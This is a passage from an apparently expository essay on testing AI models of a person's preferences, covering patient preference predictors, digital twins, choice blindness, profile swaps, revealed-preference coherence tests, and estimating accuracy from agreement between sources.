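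Some of this instability could appear without any lasting change of mind. Suppose a patient has a steady 90 per cent chance of saying yes whenever someone asks. If researchers ask twice, the answers have an 18 per cent chance of differing. If they ask seven times, the most in any of the studies, the chance of at least one change is 52 per cent. The review also took the highest figure when a study gave several, so its results are skewed towards instability. To judge a predictor, it is better to measure how often a patient's answer at one time matches their answer at a later time.

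*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites an earlier review in which most patients' preferences were stable but about 30 per cent changed unpredictably. Take a predictor that matches today's yes-or-no answer for 80 patients in 100, and suppose that 30 per cent of answers later change, independently of the predictor's errors. Of the 80 correct predictions, 56 remain correct. Of the 20 wrong ones, 6 become correct because the patient switches to the predicted answer. The predictor therefore matches 62 of the 100 later answers. In general:

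match with the later answer = a(1 − c) + (1 − a)c

Here a is the share of today's answers that the predictor matches, and c is the share of answers that later change.

| Match with today's answer | If 10% change | If 30% change | If 50% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 64.4% | 57.2% | 50% |
| 80% | 74% | 62% | 50% |
| 100% | 90% | 70% | 50% |

When 30 per cent of answers change, a perfect prediction of today's answers matches only 70 per cent of later ones. A written record of the patient's answer has the same limit. The differences between methods also shrink. If a predictor matches 80 per cent of today's answers and surrogates match 68 per cent, they match only 62 and 57.2 per cent of later answers. The gap is then 0.4 times as large, so a trial would need about six times as many people to detect it.

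The 62 per cent figure depends on the changes being independent of the predictor's errors. If patients who waver are also the hardest to predict, 12 of the 20 wrongly predicted patients might change their answers, along with 18 of the other 80. The predictor would then match 74 later answers. The number of matches could be anywhere from 50 to 90 depending on which 30 patients change, so a researcher has to measure which patients change as well as how many.

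A model could predict a patient's answers more accurately by learning how preferences change, but her later answer may not be the better guide. Murali and colleagues found studies that linked changes in preferences to hopelessness, depression and misunderstanding of the prognosis. In one, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. A model that anticipated this would gain accuracy by predicting the effect of a misunderstanding. Researchers therefore need to decide, before scoring the model, whether the target is the last answer a patient gave with a clear mind or the answer she would give at the time of the decision. Murali and colleagues conclude that doctors should prepare patients and families to decide when the time comes, rather than rely on preferences recorded in advance.

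### Unhelpful or unnecessary?

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026), the Oxford philosopher Beatrice Marchegiani argues that the personalised predictor fails whether or not it has good data. She requires a prediction to be accurate and to rest on the patient's own expressed values. If S once wrote to a friend that she would never want to live on a feeding tube, the family can read the message. Fine-tuning a model on it would discard the date, the recipient and whether she was joking. If S wrote nothing relevant, the model fills the gap with patterns from other people's writing, and may present them in a convincing imitation of her voice.

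Marchegiani instead proposes a Patient Preference Retriever, an AI tool that would find relevant statements in a patient's files, quote them with their date and source, and sort them into those for and against the treatment. The family and doctors would decide what the statements meant.

The argument is persuasive about the two extremes, but much of the evidence about a real person lies between them. Suppose S never mentioned life support but made three remarks about independence, each twice as likely to come from a woman who would refuse tube feeding as from one who would accept it. If refusal and acceptance were equally likely beforehand and the remarks are independent evidence, the odds of refusal become 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. If all three remarks simply repeat one thought, the chance is only 67 per cent. No single remark settles the question, so with the retriever the relatives would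 have to weigh the remarks together, and the accuracy of their judgement was the original problem.

Earp and colleagues published their reply a month before Marchegiani's paper, so it doesn't answer her directly, but several of its arguments still apply. They say the model should be compared with current practice, not with certainty, and that some patients have no suitable relative to consult. They also suggest the model could give its reasons, for example by citing an email in which a patient said he wouldn't want to live as his friend's father did after a stroke. The family could then check the email, but a language model can also invent a plausible reason or give one that had nothing to do with its prediction.

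As evidence that personalised models can be accurate, they cite a study in which language models given long interviews with people predicted those people's survey answers well. Marchegiani replies that the researchers put each interview directly into the model's prompt, whereas a P4 would rely on fine-tuning, and that years of emails probably wouldn't fit into a prompt. This is a fair criticism of the original design, but a developer could search the emails for relevant passages and put only those in the prompt. That would combine the two proposals and let the family read the same passages.

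To test whether the prediction adds anything, researchers could randomly give surrogates no help, the retrieved passages, the model's prediction, or both, and score their decisions against held-out answers from patients who can still speak for themselves. With one question per surrogate, each group would need about 650 surrogates for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 68 to 75 per cent. If the passages alone helped as much as the passages with a prediction, Marchegiani would be right that the prediction is unnecessary, at least for patients like those in the trial.

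Funer and Hempeler point out that an advance directive, a document setting out a person's wishes for future care, is a decision as well as evidence about what the person would decide. Even a perfect prediction of what S would have written is not something she chose. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, suggest a use that avoids this objection. They argue that when doctors have to decide based on a patient's best interests, a predictor could make their decisions more accurate and consistent, even if impersonal data has no place in substituted judgement.

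Both sides agree that a directive should take priority over a prediction. Earp and colleagues doubt that encouraging people to write directives is enough, because decades of effort have had limited success. They also cite a review that found no evidence that advance planning makes care more likely to match patients' goals. Funer and Hempeler think digital tools could improve the planning itself.

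One suggestion in the debate is to have a predictor draft a directive while the person can still correct it. Researchers could score the predictions against her corrections, and the signed document would be her own decision. But the draft might influence her answers, so researchers should ask for them before she sees it.

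## Asking people to judge models of themselves

While a person can still answer questions, a designer can show them the model's description of them, or its predictions, and ask whether they are accurate. This takes little effort, needs no record of past choices, and lets the person make the judgment. It catches some errors that other tests would miss. But people approve of descriptions that fit almost everyone, and they give confident reasons for choices they did not make.

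### What people can correct

People are good at spotting false facts about themselves. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, used a language model to extract statements about users from their chats, and asked annotators whether the chats supported them. Of the 1,225 statements that left annotators unsure, 54 per cent were overgeneralisations, such as that someone was learning French, based on a single translation request. Another 16 per cent presented details of a task as facts about the user, such as five years in marketing taken from a fictional cover letter. The annotators were strangers who had only the chats to go by, and the users could have settled most of these cases quickly.

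People can also add information missing from the data. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK to build agents that would represent them on household energy. One woman said she would rather be cold than give up her beautiful windows. A man wanted his agent to account for a health condition that could make advice to turn down the heating dangerous.

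It helps if the model shows its evidence. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang, Cutrell, Marshall and colleagues (2026) tested a system that rates people's communication style from 90 days of workplace messages and meetings, and links its ratings to excerpts. Twenty employees rated themselves and then reviewed the system's ratings. They agreed with the system in 141 of 411 reviews and rejected its rating in 142. Some of the agreement meant little, because the system gave the lowest score by default when it found no examples of anger, and people readily agreed that they never lost their temper at work.

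### Two reasons to distrust approval

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) gave 39 psychology students a personality test and, a week later, gave each a typed sketch with their name on it. The sketches all contained the same 13 statements, mostly from an astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." The students rated, from 0 to 5, how well the sketch revealed their personality, and the average was 4.3.

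Forer's students accepted about ten of the 13 statements on average. Thirty-eight agreed that they sometimes seriously doubted their decisions, but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. One student accepted only five statements and still gave the test 4 out of 5. As Forer concluded, judging statements one at a time was therefore more informative than an overall rating.

A person's approval of a description is weaker evidence that it is about them if people would often approve of somebody else's description too. Suppose a description has an even chance of being about the person reading it, and 90 per cent of people approve of their own. If 85 per cent would also approve of a stranger's, approval raises the chance only to 51 per cent. If 30 per cent would, it raises the chance to 75 per cent.

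Some evaluations of digital twins report people's approval of their own twins as validation. In *CogniPair* (2025), 20 people watched their twins on simulated speed dates, rated the twins' fidelity at 5.6 out of 7 and agreed with 74 per cent of their choices. To interpret these figures, we would need to know how the same people rated a stranger's twin.

Asking people to explain their approval doesn't solve the problem. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, a failure the researchers called choice blindness. Some justified their choice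 by features that only the rejected face had, and explanations after a swap were on average as detailed and confident as ordinary ones.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the experiment with 50 people comparing answers from an AI. They missed 91 per cent of 200 swaps. One participant rejected an answer that called Lucifer a planet, then praised it after the swap as specific and accurate. People may notice more swaps on subjects they care about. In earlier work that Wu cites, they noticed between a third and a half of swaps involving their moral and political views. But someone judging a model's prediction often has no earlier choice to remember, so they have even less to alert them to a mistake.

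### Choosing between two models of oneself

People may still be able to tell which of two models represents them better. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested this with 267 people in the United States, who first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions describing their preferences, which they could do while consulting their choices, and picked one of two AI agents to choose for them in future. Data-AI received their 13 choices, and Prompt-AI received their written instructions. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.5.

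Participants then chose one option from each of 13 new pairs themselves, without knowing that the researchers would compare their choices with the agents' predictions. Their bonus could depend on any of the agents' choices, so they had a reason to write useful instructions and pick the better agent.

| What the predictor received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Claude, no information about the person | 65% |
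| Claude, the person's written instructions | 71% |
| Claude, instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| Claude, the 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

Data-AI did better for 46 per cent of people, Prompt-AI for 28 per cent, and the two tied for the rest. About three-quarters therefore conveyed their preferences at least as well through choices as through instructions. Two choices, if not too easy, were enough to match the average instructions. Claude's instructions did better than people's own, so the problem seems to be what people write rather than the use of words.

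Leaving out ties, 56 per cent of people had picked the agent that did better for them, which is not significantly more than chance. The researchers also paid people for correctly guessing how many questions each agent would get right. On average, those who had picked Prompt-AI believed it did better than Data-AI, but it did worse; those who had picked Data-AI correctly believed it did better, but greatly overestimated its lead.

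The 56 per cent figure probably understates how well people can do this. The agents disagreed on about a quarter of the questions, so roughly three questions decided which agent did better for a given person. With so few questions, even someone with perfect insight would often pick the agent that did worse, just by bad luck. The mistaken beliefs are stronger evidence, because luck largely cancels out in an average over many people.

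The experiment also favours learning from choices, since the agents were tested on predicting more choices of the same kind. Ellis and Huang point out that agents are harder to evaluate when people's actions differ from what they say, for example because of impatience. An agent that learned from the choices of the man in bed might be very good at predicting that he will watch car crashes tonight.

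### Does helping to build a model make people trust it too much?

Fell's participants filled in a survey, and GPT-5 used their answers to write a description of each of them. In an hour-long interview, they corrected the description and answered three questions about energy policy and services. They then saw their agent's answers to the same questions. If the answers differed significantly, Fell updated the description and ran the agent again. Later, the participants and their agents separately answered questions about five new scenarios.

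Ten of the 12 people strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. On the new scenarios, however, the agents ranged from matching the direction of every answer their person gave to missing almost all of them. No agent chose "neither", though some people did. Whenever a person and their agent disagreed about slowing electric-car charging at times of low renewable generation, the agent supported the idea. The agents did best when most people gave similar answers, which is when knowing the individual matters least.

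Fell argues that taking part can act as an "overtrust engine". People see the agent fixed until it agrees with them, enjoy recognising themselves in it, and want something they helped make to succeed. Agents that mention a person's own circumstances can also make general opinions seem personal. For example, one participant was pleased that her agent remembered she needed her cooker.

This is plausible, but the study can't show that participation caused the trust, because nobody received a ready-made agent for comparison. A simpler explanation is that participants never saw their agent's answers to the new scenarios, so they judged it by an interview in which mistakes had led to repairs. Anyone who saw only the results of that interview might have trusted the agent just as much. The study also didn't measure how often people give the same answer when asked again (retest agreement), so some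 of the mismatches may reflect people's own inconsistency. But inconsistency wouldn't explain why the agents were never neutral or why the disagreements about charging all went the same way.

To test whether helping to build an agent makes people overtrust it, researchers could randomly assign people to help build their agent or to receive one made from the same survey, and ask both groups what percentage of new questions it would get right. Suppose the builders expect 85 per cent and their agents get 65 per cent, while the others expect 70 per cent and theirs get 60 per cent. Participation has improved accuracy by 5 points but raised expectations by 15, adding 10 points of overtrust. If the second group had expected 80 per cent, both groups would have overestimated their agents by 20 points, and participation would have added no overtrust.

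### Automated judges

Developers can use a language model instead of people to judge personalised answers, but its ratings may differ from theirs. Zhang and colleagues compared five such judges with three human annotators, who saw a generic answer and a personalised one in random order and said which they preferred. The annotators rated 54.6 per cent of the personalised answers as no better than the generic ones. All five models rated personalisation more highly than the annotators did, and the best model's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.37 with the human ones.

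The annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only about 0.33 on average. Averaging three people's ratings removes some individual quirks, so a judge that perfectly captured their shared opinion should reach a correlation of about 0.77 with the average. The best judge's correlation is well below that. The annotators were also not the users, so even a perfect score would only show that the judge agreed with strangers about what someone else would like.

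Several of the open-weight judges gave higher scores to answers that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, such as an interest in machine learning. The human annotators showed almost no such preference. Using several automated judges may not help, because they can share the same mistake. When deciding which facts about a user were relevant to a request, language models agreed with one another more than people did, but they marked 40 to 60 per cent of the facts as relevant, while each annotator marked about 20 per cent.

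### A blinded protocol

A better test still relies on people's judgement, but prevents them from simply approving whatever they see:

1. The person answers the questions before seeing any predictions, and answers some of them again a few weeks later.
2. The person rates predictions from their own model and from a stranger's, in random order, without knowing which is which.
3. After several days, the person reconsiders the disagreements and explains them.

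The first step provides held-out answers and shows how consistent the person is. The second measures how much of the person's approval depends on the model being their own. Suppose 40 people each rate ten predictions from their own model and ten from a stranger's on a seven-point scale, and the average ratings are 5.6 and 5.1. Knowing the individual has added only half a point, so reporting the 5.6 alone would be misleading. The researchers could also ask people which set of predictions is theirs. At least 27 of the 40 would need to be right for the result to be statistically distinguishable from guessing.

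The stranger should be similar to the person in age, sex and circumstances. Otherwise, a model that captured only that the person is a retired woman could win the comparison. The researchers should also remove names and other giveaways, such as the cooker, and make the two sets similar in length and style. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) made a related comparison and found that what people wrote was closer in meaning to their own twin's writing than to a random twin's. Researchers can automate this kind of comparison, but a person's blind ratings also show whether that person can recognise the difference.

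Shang and colleagues used part of this design. Their 20 participants ranked three unlabelled responses to each of ten workplace situations. The response based on the system's profile came first 42.5 per cent of the time, a generic one 32.5 per cent and one based on the person's self-ratings 25 per cent. The profile seems to have helped, though the generic response did better than participants' praise for their profiles might suggest. A fourth response, based on a colleague's profile, would have shown whether the advantage came from information about the individual or about how people in that workplace write.

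### When someone moves towards the model

In about 18 per cent of reviews, Shang and colleagues' participants changed their self-rating to match the system's or settled on something in between. The researchers take this as a sign that some people had misjudged themselves at first. That is probably true of the man who saw examples of how much he spoke in meetings and decided that he had underestimated it. But the system also tended to overrate desirable qualities such as precision, so people may have accepted some ratings because they were flattering. Suggestion can also have lasting effects. Wu cites experiments in which swapping people's choices changed their later preferences.

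A model's accuracy should be measured against the person's original answers, with any later changes reported separately. If a model matches 70 of 100 original answers and the person later accepts nine of its other 30 predictions, its accuracy is 70 per cent, not 79.

If the target is the person's reflective preference, the revised answers may be the better test, but the person must also reconsider the agreements, because reviewing only the disagreements can raise the model's score but never lower it. Suppose the person reviews all 100 answers, accepts nine of the 30 predictions they had disagreed with, and rejects seven of the 70 they had agreed with. The model's score rises from 70 to 72, whereas reviewing only the disagreements would have raised it to 79. During the review, the person should see both answers, with the best argument for each, without being told which is the model's. Otherwise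 they might choose the model's answer only because it came with an argument.

The researchers should also show people some answers from a stranger's model that contradict their own. If people accept 30 per cent of the contrary answers from their own model and 25 per cent of those from the stranger's, most of the changes are probably due to suggestion. Asking the same questions a month later, without showing the predictions, would reveal which changes last.

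The designer should also consider the person's reasons for changing an answer. Suppose the man in bed ticked documentaries, his twin predicted comedy, and he now says the twin is right. If he explains that he gave up on the last six documentaries within five minutes, the designer can check the log for evidence that is independent of the twin. If he says only that comedy sounds like him, the designer should keep documentaries as his answer for now and ask again in a month.

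## Tests that need no known right answer

Asking again in a month doesn't help if the question is what the man would watch with a newborn, or what an unconscious patient would choose. A designer can still look for signs that the model is wrong. The five tests below do this without the right answer to that question, though some use the person's answers to other questions. A wrong model can pass any of these tests, so a tester needs to know how that can happen.

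### Planted preferences

If the designer invents the users, there is no doubt about what they value. The procedure is:

1. Give each simulated user a set of values and generate choices from them, with as many choices per user, and as much inconsistency, as in the real data.
2. Fit the preference model to some of the choices.
3. Compare the values it infers, and its predictions of the remaining choices, with the planted values.

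*Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (Zhang, Dao and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that uses 40 comparisons to learn which game-controller vibrations a person likes. The system recovered a simulated user's preferences, then predicted 92.3 per cent of further choices by 13 real people. Each person made only four further choices, and three of those compared the vibration the system rated highest with one it rated as middling or worst, so the system would probably do worse on close choices.

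Planting is also useful when a model finds nothing personal in real data, because either the people or the method could be responsible. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each person's preferences into a shared part and a personal part:

score of a response for person u = e · V(w + dᵤ)

Here e is a list of numbers describing the response, V is a set of directions in which responses can differ, w is the weighting everyone shares, and dᵤ is how this person's weighting differs from it. With 60 simulated users, each user's own fitted preferences predicted that user's held-out choices about 40 percentage points better than another user's did. On PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets of real people's choices between AI responses, the difference was about zero.

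PRISM has few choices per person, so the researchers planted opposite preferences in two groups of users, using PRISM's real responses and 15 comparisons per user. Accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent, so the method can find a strong personal preference in that little data. But the weakest preference they planted was half the size of a typical difference between two responses, and the method might miss a weaker one. It is better to plant preferences of several strengths and report the weakest that the model recovers.

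Errors in the data can also produce a false pass. Eldagla and colleagues found that the published code for an earlier method stored chosen responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks. Accuracy was about 98 per cent, and fell to about 59 per cent once they fixed the formatting. An easy safeguard is to randomly shuffle which response counts as chosen before running any of the code, so that there is no real preference to learn. Accuracy should then fall to 50 per cent, but here it would have stayed near 98 because the code would still have formatted the two responses differently.

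A model that passes can recover values from the kind of choices the simulated users make, but it may still be wrong about real people, who may choose differently. For example, a simulated version of the man in bed might value comedy at 2, documentaries at 1 and car crashes at 0, but choose after eleven at night as if car crashes were worth 3 more. A model that assumes every late-night choice reflects his values will rank car crashes first and fail. A model with a term for late-night temptation may pass, but only because the designer put the same temptation into both the user and the model. Some of the simulated users should choose in ways that violate the model's assumptions.

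### Profile swaps

A profile swap checks whether a model's predictions depend on whose profile it has. The tester scores the model's predictions of a person's held-out answers three times, once with that person's profile, once with another person's and once with none. If there are no held-out answers, the tester can at least count how often the swap changes a prediction, since a model whose predictions rarely change isn't modelling the individual.

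*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is important to include the version with no profile. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with a list of what the asker wanted from an answer, one answer that meets those wants and one that avoids them. Several reward models, which score AI responses, picked the right answer 70 to 75 per cent of the time without knowing anything about the person, and the best result was 75.94 per cent. A model that saw the actual list scored 98 to 99 per cent.

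Ma and colleagues explain that personal wants overlap with general good sense. Someone with a problem at work may want advice on talking to their supervisor, which most people would consider good advice. The claim that the answers differ only in how well they suit the individual is too strong, because they also differed in general quality and style. Human raters gave the right answers 4.89 to 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the wrong ones 4.30 to 4.55. Simple classifiers given only features of style, such as how often an answer used common function words, were right 61 to 65 per cent of the time.

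A personalised model that scores 70 per cent on such a test may have learned very little about any individual. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with 8 billion parameters using five personalisation methods. The method that scored highest with profiles reached 70.5 per cent, and it scored 67.3 per cent without them. The profiles therefore added only about 3 of the roughly 20 points by which it beat chance.

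The choice of stranger also affects the result. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) replaced the six items in each user's profile. Accuracy fell by 10.1 points when the new items came from a random user and by 3.6 when they came from a similar user, but by only 0.9 when they were a mixture of other people's items on the same topics. Most of the accuracy that seemed to come from knowing the individual therefore came from knowing their topics. Knowing the topics may be enough for a news recommender, but it is weak evidence that a digital twin reproduces someone's judgement.

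Even a meaningless profile can have an effect. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an automated judge preferred unpersonalised responses in 62.5 per cent of comparisons when it knew nothing about the user, and in 54.8 per cent when it saw the user's profile. Scrambling the profile removed 57 per cent of this 7.7-point shift, so about 3 points didn't depend on having the right profile.

*Less Is Personal* (2026) gives a profile credit for being specific to the user only if it beats an empty profile as well as a stranger's. This matters because a model could score 70 per cent with no profile, 66 with the person's own and 58 with a stranger's. The person's profile would then be 8 points better than the stranger's but would make the predictions worse than using no profile. For twins, a basic demographic profile is another useful comparison. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a test in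 which accuracy was 0.765 with demographics alone and 0.757 with 500 of the person's own answers.

A model that passes uses information about this person, but that information could still be misleading, just as the man's late-night taps misrepresent what he values. A model can also pass because the profile contains the answer, such as a message in which he mentions his choice.

### Coherence

Someone who prefers comedy to documentaries and documentaries to sleep should not prefer sleep to comedy. To look for such cycles, the tester has the model choose between every pair of options in a set. Ten options form 120 groups of three, and a model that chose at random would produce cycles in about 30 of them. A model that gives each option a fixed number and always picks the higher one can never produce a cycle. The test is therefore useful only for models that answer each question separately, such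 as language-model twins.

For choices made within a budget, economists use a stricter condition, the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). As *Revealed Rationality* (2026) explains, choosing basket A when basket B cost no more reveals a preference for A. Such preferences can also run through a chain of baskets. If a person has revealed a preference for A over B in either way, GARP requires

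p · A ≥ p · B

where p is the set of prices at which the person chose B. In other words, the person must not have chosen B when A was cheaper. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices fits some stable set of values if and only if it satisfies this condition.

Suppose a twin has £10 to spend on film rentals. When comedies cost £1 and documentaries £2, it picks two comedies and four documentaries. When the prices are reversed, it picks four comedies and two documentaries. Each time, the other basket would have cost only £8. The twin's choices imply that it prefers each basket to the other, which violates GARP.

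The critical cost efficiency index measures how serious such violations are. A choice counts as revealing a preference only if the rejected basket cost no more than a fraction e of what the person spent, and the index is the largest e at which the violations disappear. It is 0.8 here, and 1 for a fully consistent set of choices.

A coherent model can easily be wrong. A perfect model of the wrong person would have no more cycles than that person does, and a ranking with every preference reversed still has no cycles. An accurate model can also be incoherent, because people are. *GARP-EFM* (2026) checked 50 budgeted choices by each of 154 real consumers. Only 20 of the consumers (13 per cent) satisfied GARP, so a perfect model of any of the other 134 would fail the test.

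A model of someone's behaviour should therefore be about as inconsistent as the person. If the man's own index is 0.9 and his twin's is 1, the twin is too consistent. If the target is his reflective preference, he might remove some contradictions after thinking about them, but the designer should ask him which choice he would give up. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that language models' results on such tests depend on the prompt and the model version.

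Logical contradictions are clearer evidence of error than inconsistent tastes. If a model predicts that a patient would refuse all artificial nutrition and would also accept a feeding tube in the same circumstances, at least one prediction is wrong, whatever she values. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) combined such checks with agreement between predictors and estimated accuracy to within a few per cent of the true figure on four real datasets.

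### Invariance and sensitivity

A prediction of what someone would choose on reflection should change when a relevant fact changes, but not when the tester rewords the question or reorders the options. For example, telling the twin that the man has to get up at five should make it more likely to predict that he would choose sleep, but listing documentaries before comedy should not affect its prediction.

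The tester writes several equivalent versions of each question, plus a version that changes one relevant fact, and records in advance which way that change should move the prediction. Running each version several times shows how much the model's answers vary by chance.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) used both kinds of change to study when AI agents should check with their users. The benchmark is about delegation in general, but the same method applies to a model of one person's preferences. Ten language models read short scenarios in which an agent was about to take an action such as deleting a file, and chose whether to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse.

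Presenting 48 of the scenarios in five equivalent ways changed how often a model chose to act. The largest change was 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 but 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B, whose choices changed most with wording in the style of a company policy. Varying the order of the options brought every model's choices closer to those of human annotators, although the improvement was close to zero for one model.

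For the other kind of change, Pochampally wrote 48 pairs of scenarios meant to differ in a single feature, such as whether the user could recover a deleted file. A simple keyword rule, written after seeing the benchmark, agreed with the annotators on 69.1 per cent of scenarios, so it would have ranked above eight of the ten models on agreement alone. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs (19 per cent), whereas the models responded as intended in 46 to 71 per cent of them.

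Pairs that differ in only one way are hard to write. A review found that 13 of the 24 pairs meant to change only stakes or reversibility also changed something else. Claude Opus 4.8's average response to higher stakes was 65 points across all the stakes pairs and 100 points across those that changed only the stakes.

A model that passes both parts of the test is less likely to rely on superficial cues. But a model that always gives the same answer passes every invariance test, and a model that has learned only how people in general react to an early start passes the sensitivity test. The tester can also be wrong about which facts matter. A fact about heating bills that would sway most people might not sway the woman in Fell's study who cared more about her windows than about being warm. Asking the person beforehand what would change their mind is safer.

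If the target is what the person will actually say, the twin's answers should shift with the wording whenever the person's would.

### Agreement between independent sources

Suppose three sources predict the man's answers to the same yes-or-no questions: a twin built from his messages, his partner, and a model based on the time limits he has set. Even if nobody knows the right answers, we can count how often the sources agree.

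Two assumptions are enough to turn agreement into accuracy. The sources' errors must be independent, so that one source's mistake on a question doesn't make another's more likely. They must also be symmetric, so that each source is equally likely to be wrong whether the right answer is yes or no. Two sources with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

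Let u = 2a − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect source. Let c = 2 × agreement − 1. The equation then becomes

c₁₂ = u₁u₂

Three sources give three equations of this kind, and solving them for the first source gives

u₁ = √(c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃)

Suppose the twin and the partner agree on 70 per cent of questions, the twin and the time-limit model on 66 per cent, and the partner and the time-limit model on 62 per cent. The three values of c are 0.40, 0.32 and 0.24.

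| Source | u | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Twin | √(0.40 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.73 | 87% |
| Partner | √(0.40 × 0.24 / 0.32) = 0.55 | 77% |
| Time-limit model | √(0.32 × 0.24 / 0.40) = 0.44 | 72% |

Accuracies of 13, 23 and 28 per cent would produce the same agreement. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) rules these out by assuming that most of the sources are better than chance.

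The estimates also need many questions. With 200 questions, the standard error of the 62 per cent figure is about 3.4 points. The twin's estimated accuracy would be 98 per cent if the true figure were 57 per cent, and 81 per cent if it were 67 per cent.

The symmetry assumption can fail badly. If three sources have no information about the man and each answers yes at random 80 per cent of the time, any two of them agree on 68 per cent of questions. The formula then gives each source an accuracy of 80 per cent, but each would be right only half the time if the right answers were evenly split between yes and no.

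A method published by the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene in 1979 avoids this assumption by giving each source separate error rates for questions whose right answer is yes and questions whose right answer is no. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) sets out the calculation, which repeats these steps:

1. Start with a guess at each right answer, such as the majority vote.
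2. Estimate each source's two error rates, and the share of answers that are yes, as if the guesses were correct.
3. Use these estimates to calculate a new probability for each right answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In its basic form, this method still assumes that errors are independent once the right answer is known. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests that this is plausible for advisers who haven't spoken to one another, or for algorithms that use different designs or sources of information. Neither condition holds for three twins that run on the same language model.

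Suppose three such twins are each right 60 per cent of the time. On half the questions, all three give the same answer, taken from the language model's stereotype of a man his age. On the rest, their errors are independent. Any two of them then agree on 76 per cent of questions, and the formula gives an accuracy of 86 per cent for each.

Replacing one twin with the man's partner doesn't solve the problem. Suppose she is right 70 per cent of the time and her errors are independent of the twins'. She agrees with each twin on 54 per cent of questions. The formula still estimates each remaining twin's accuracy at 86 per cent and hers at only 56, although she is the most accurate of the three. To get the right figures, the tester would have to use one twin and two other sources, with all three making independent errors.

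*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) proposes adding a fourth source and repeating the calculation for every group of three. In its experiments, the estimates matched across groups when the errors were weakly correlated and differed when they were strongly correlated. But four twins with a shared stereotype would all get 86 per cent in every group, so matching estimates don't prove independence. The shared errors can't be calculated directly without further assumptions, because with three sources there are seven unknown error rates, counting those for each pair and for all three together, but only four agreement rates.

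Psychologists use the term convergent validity for agreement between different ways of measuring the same thing. They also check that measures of different things don't agree only because the method is the same. For twins, this means comparing the man's twin with a stranger's. If two of the man's twins agree on 76 per cent of questions, and his twin agrees with the stranger's twin on 74 per cent, very little of the agreement is specific to him.

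When independent sources agree, they probably all reflect something real about the person, but it may not be the preference we are trying to measure. Three models trained on different parts of the man's late-night history could all predict that he wants to watch car crashes.

### Acting on an uncertain model

A model that has passed these tests will still be wrong sometimes, so a system that acts on its predictions needs an estimate of how likely an error is. A model's confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the predictions it makes with 80 per cent confidence are right. The designer can check this on held-out answers, but the calibration may not hold for different kinds of questions. The invariance test can also reveal overconfidence, since 95 per cent confidence in a prediction of comedy is hard to justify if only six of ten equivalent wordings lead to that prediction.

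When the person is available, the system can ask instead of acting. If the person would choose correctly when asked, acting is better only when

confidence > 1 − (cost of asking / cost of a mistake)

If a question causes the user 1 unit of annoyance and a mistake causes 10, the system should act without asking only when its confidence is above 90 per cent. If a mistake causes 200, the threshold is 99.5 per cent. The rule fails if the confidence is wrong. In the first case, a model with 95 per cent confidence that is right only 80 per cent of the time will act and cause an expected 2 units of annoyance, when asking would have caused 1.

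Choosing questions well also helps. Zhang and colleagues' vibration system picks the comparison that should reduce its uncertainty most, and gives less weight to answers people say they are unsure about.

Language models don't reliably ask when they should. Every model in *DelegationBench* asked less often when it carried out the task with tools than when it judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5 per cent of cases when judging and 4.2 per cent when acting. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but a designer should test the system while it is acting. Three of the models followed explicit rules almost perfectly, with balanced accuracy of 97 to 100 per cent, which suggests that the designer should specify when to ask instead of leaving that decision to the model.

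Some preferences form only when a person sees the options, so an agent sometimes has to show what is available before asking what the person wants. In *ACCORD* (2026), agents shopped and booked travel for simulated users, some of whom wanted a feature only after learning that it existed. The strongest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied all of a user's preferences less than 30 per cent of the time. Prompting the models to decide explicitly between asking and acting didn't help.

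Once the system starts acting, it should record each prediction, how confident it was, what it did, and whether the person overrode it. Overrides alone are a poor measure of error, because people leave unwelcome defaults in place and override limits they later wish they had kept. The designer should also ask people, some weeks later, about a random sample of the system's decisions, including ones they didn't override.

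Suppose the system acts 1,000 times and people override it 30 times, which looks like an error rate of 3 per cent. When asked a month later, they stand by 20 of the overrides, but they regret 12 of a random 100 decisions they had left alone. That implies about 116 regretted decisions among the 970 they didn't override, so the system was wrong about 136 times, or nearly 14 per cent. If its average confidence was 95 per cent, it should have asked more often.
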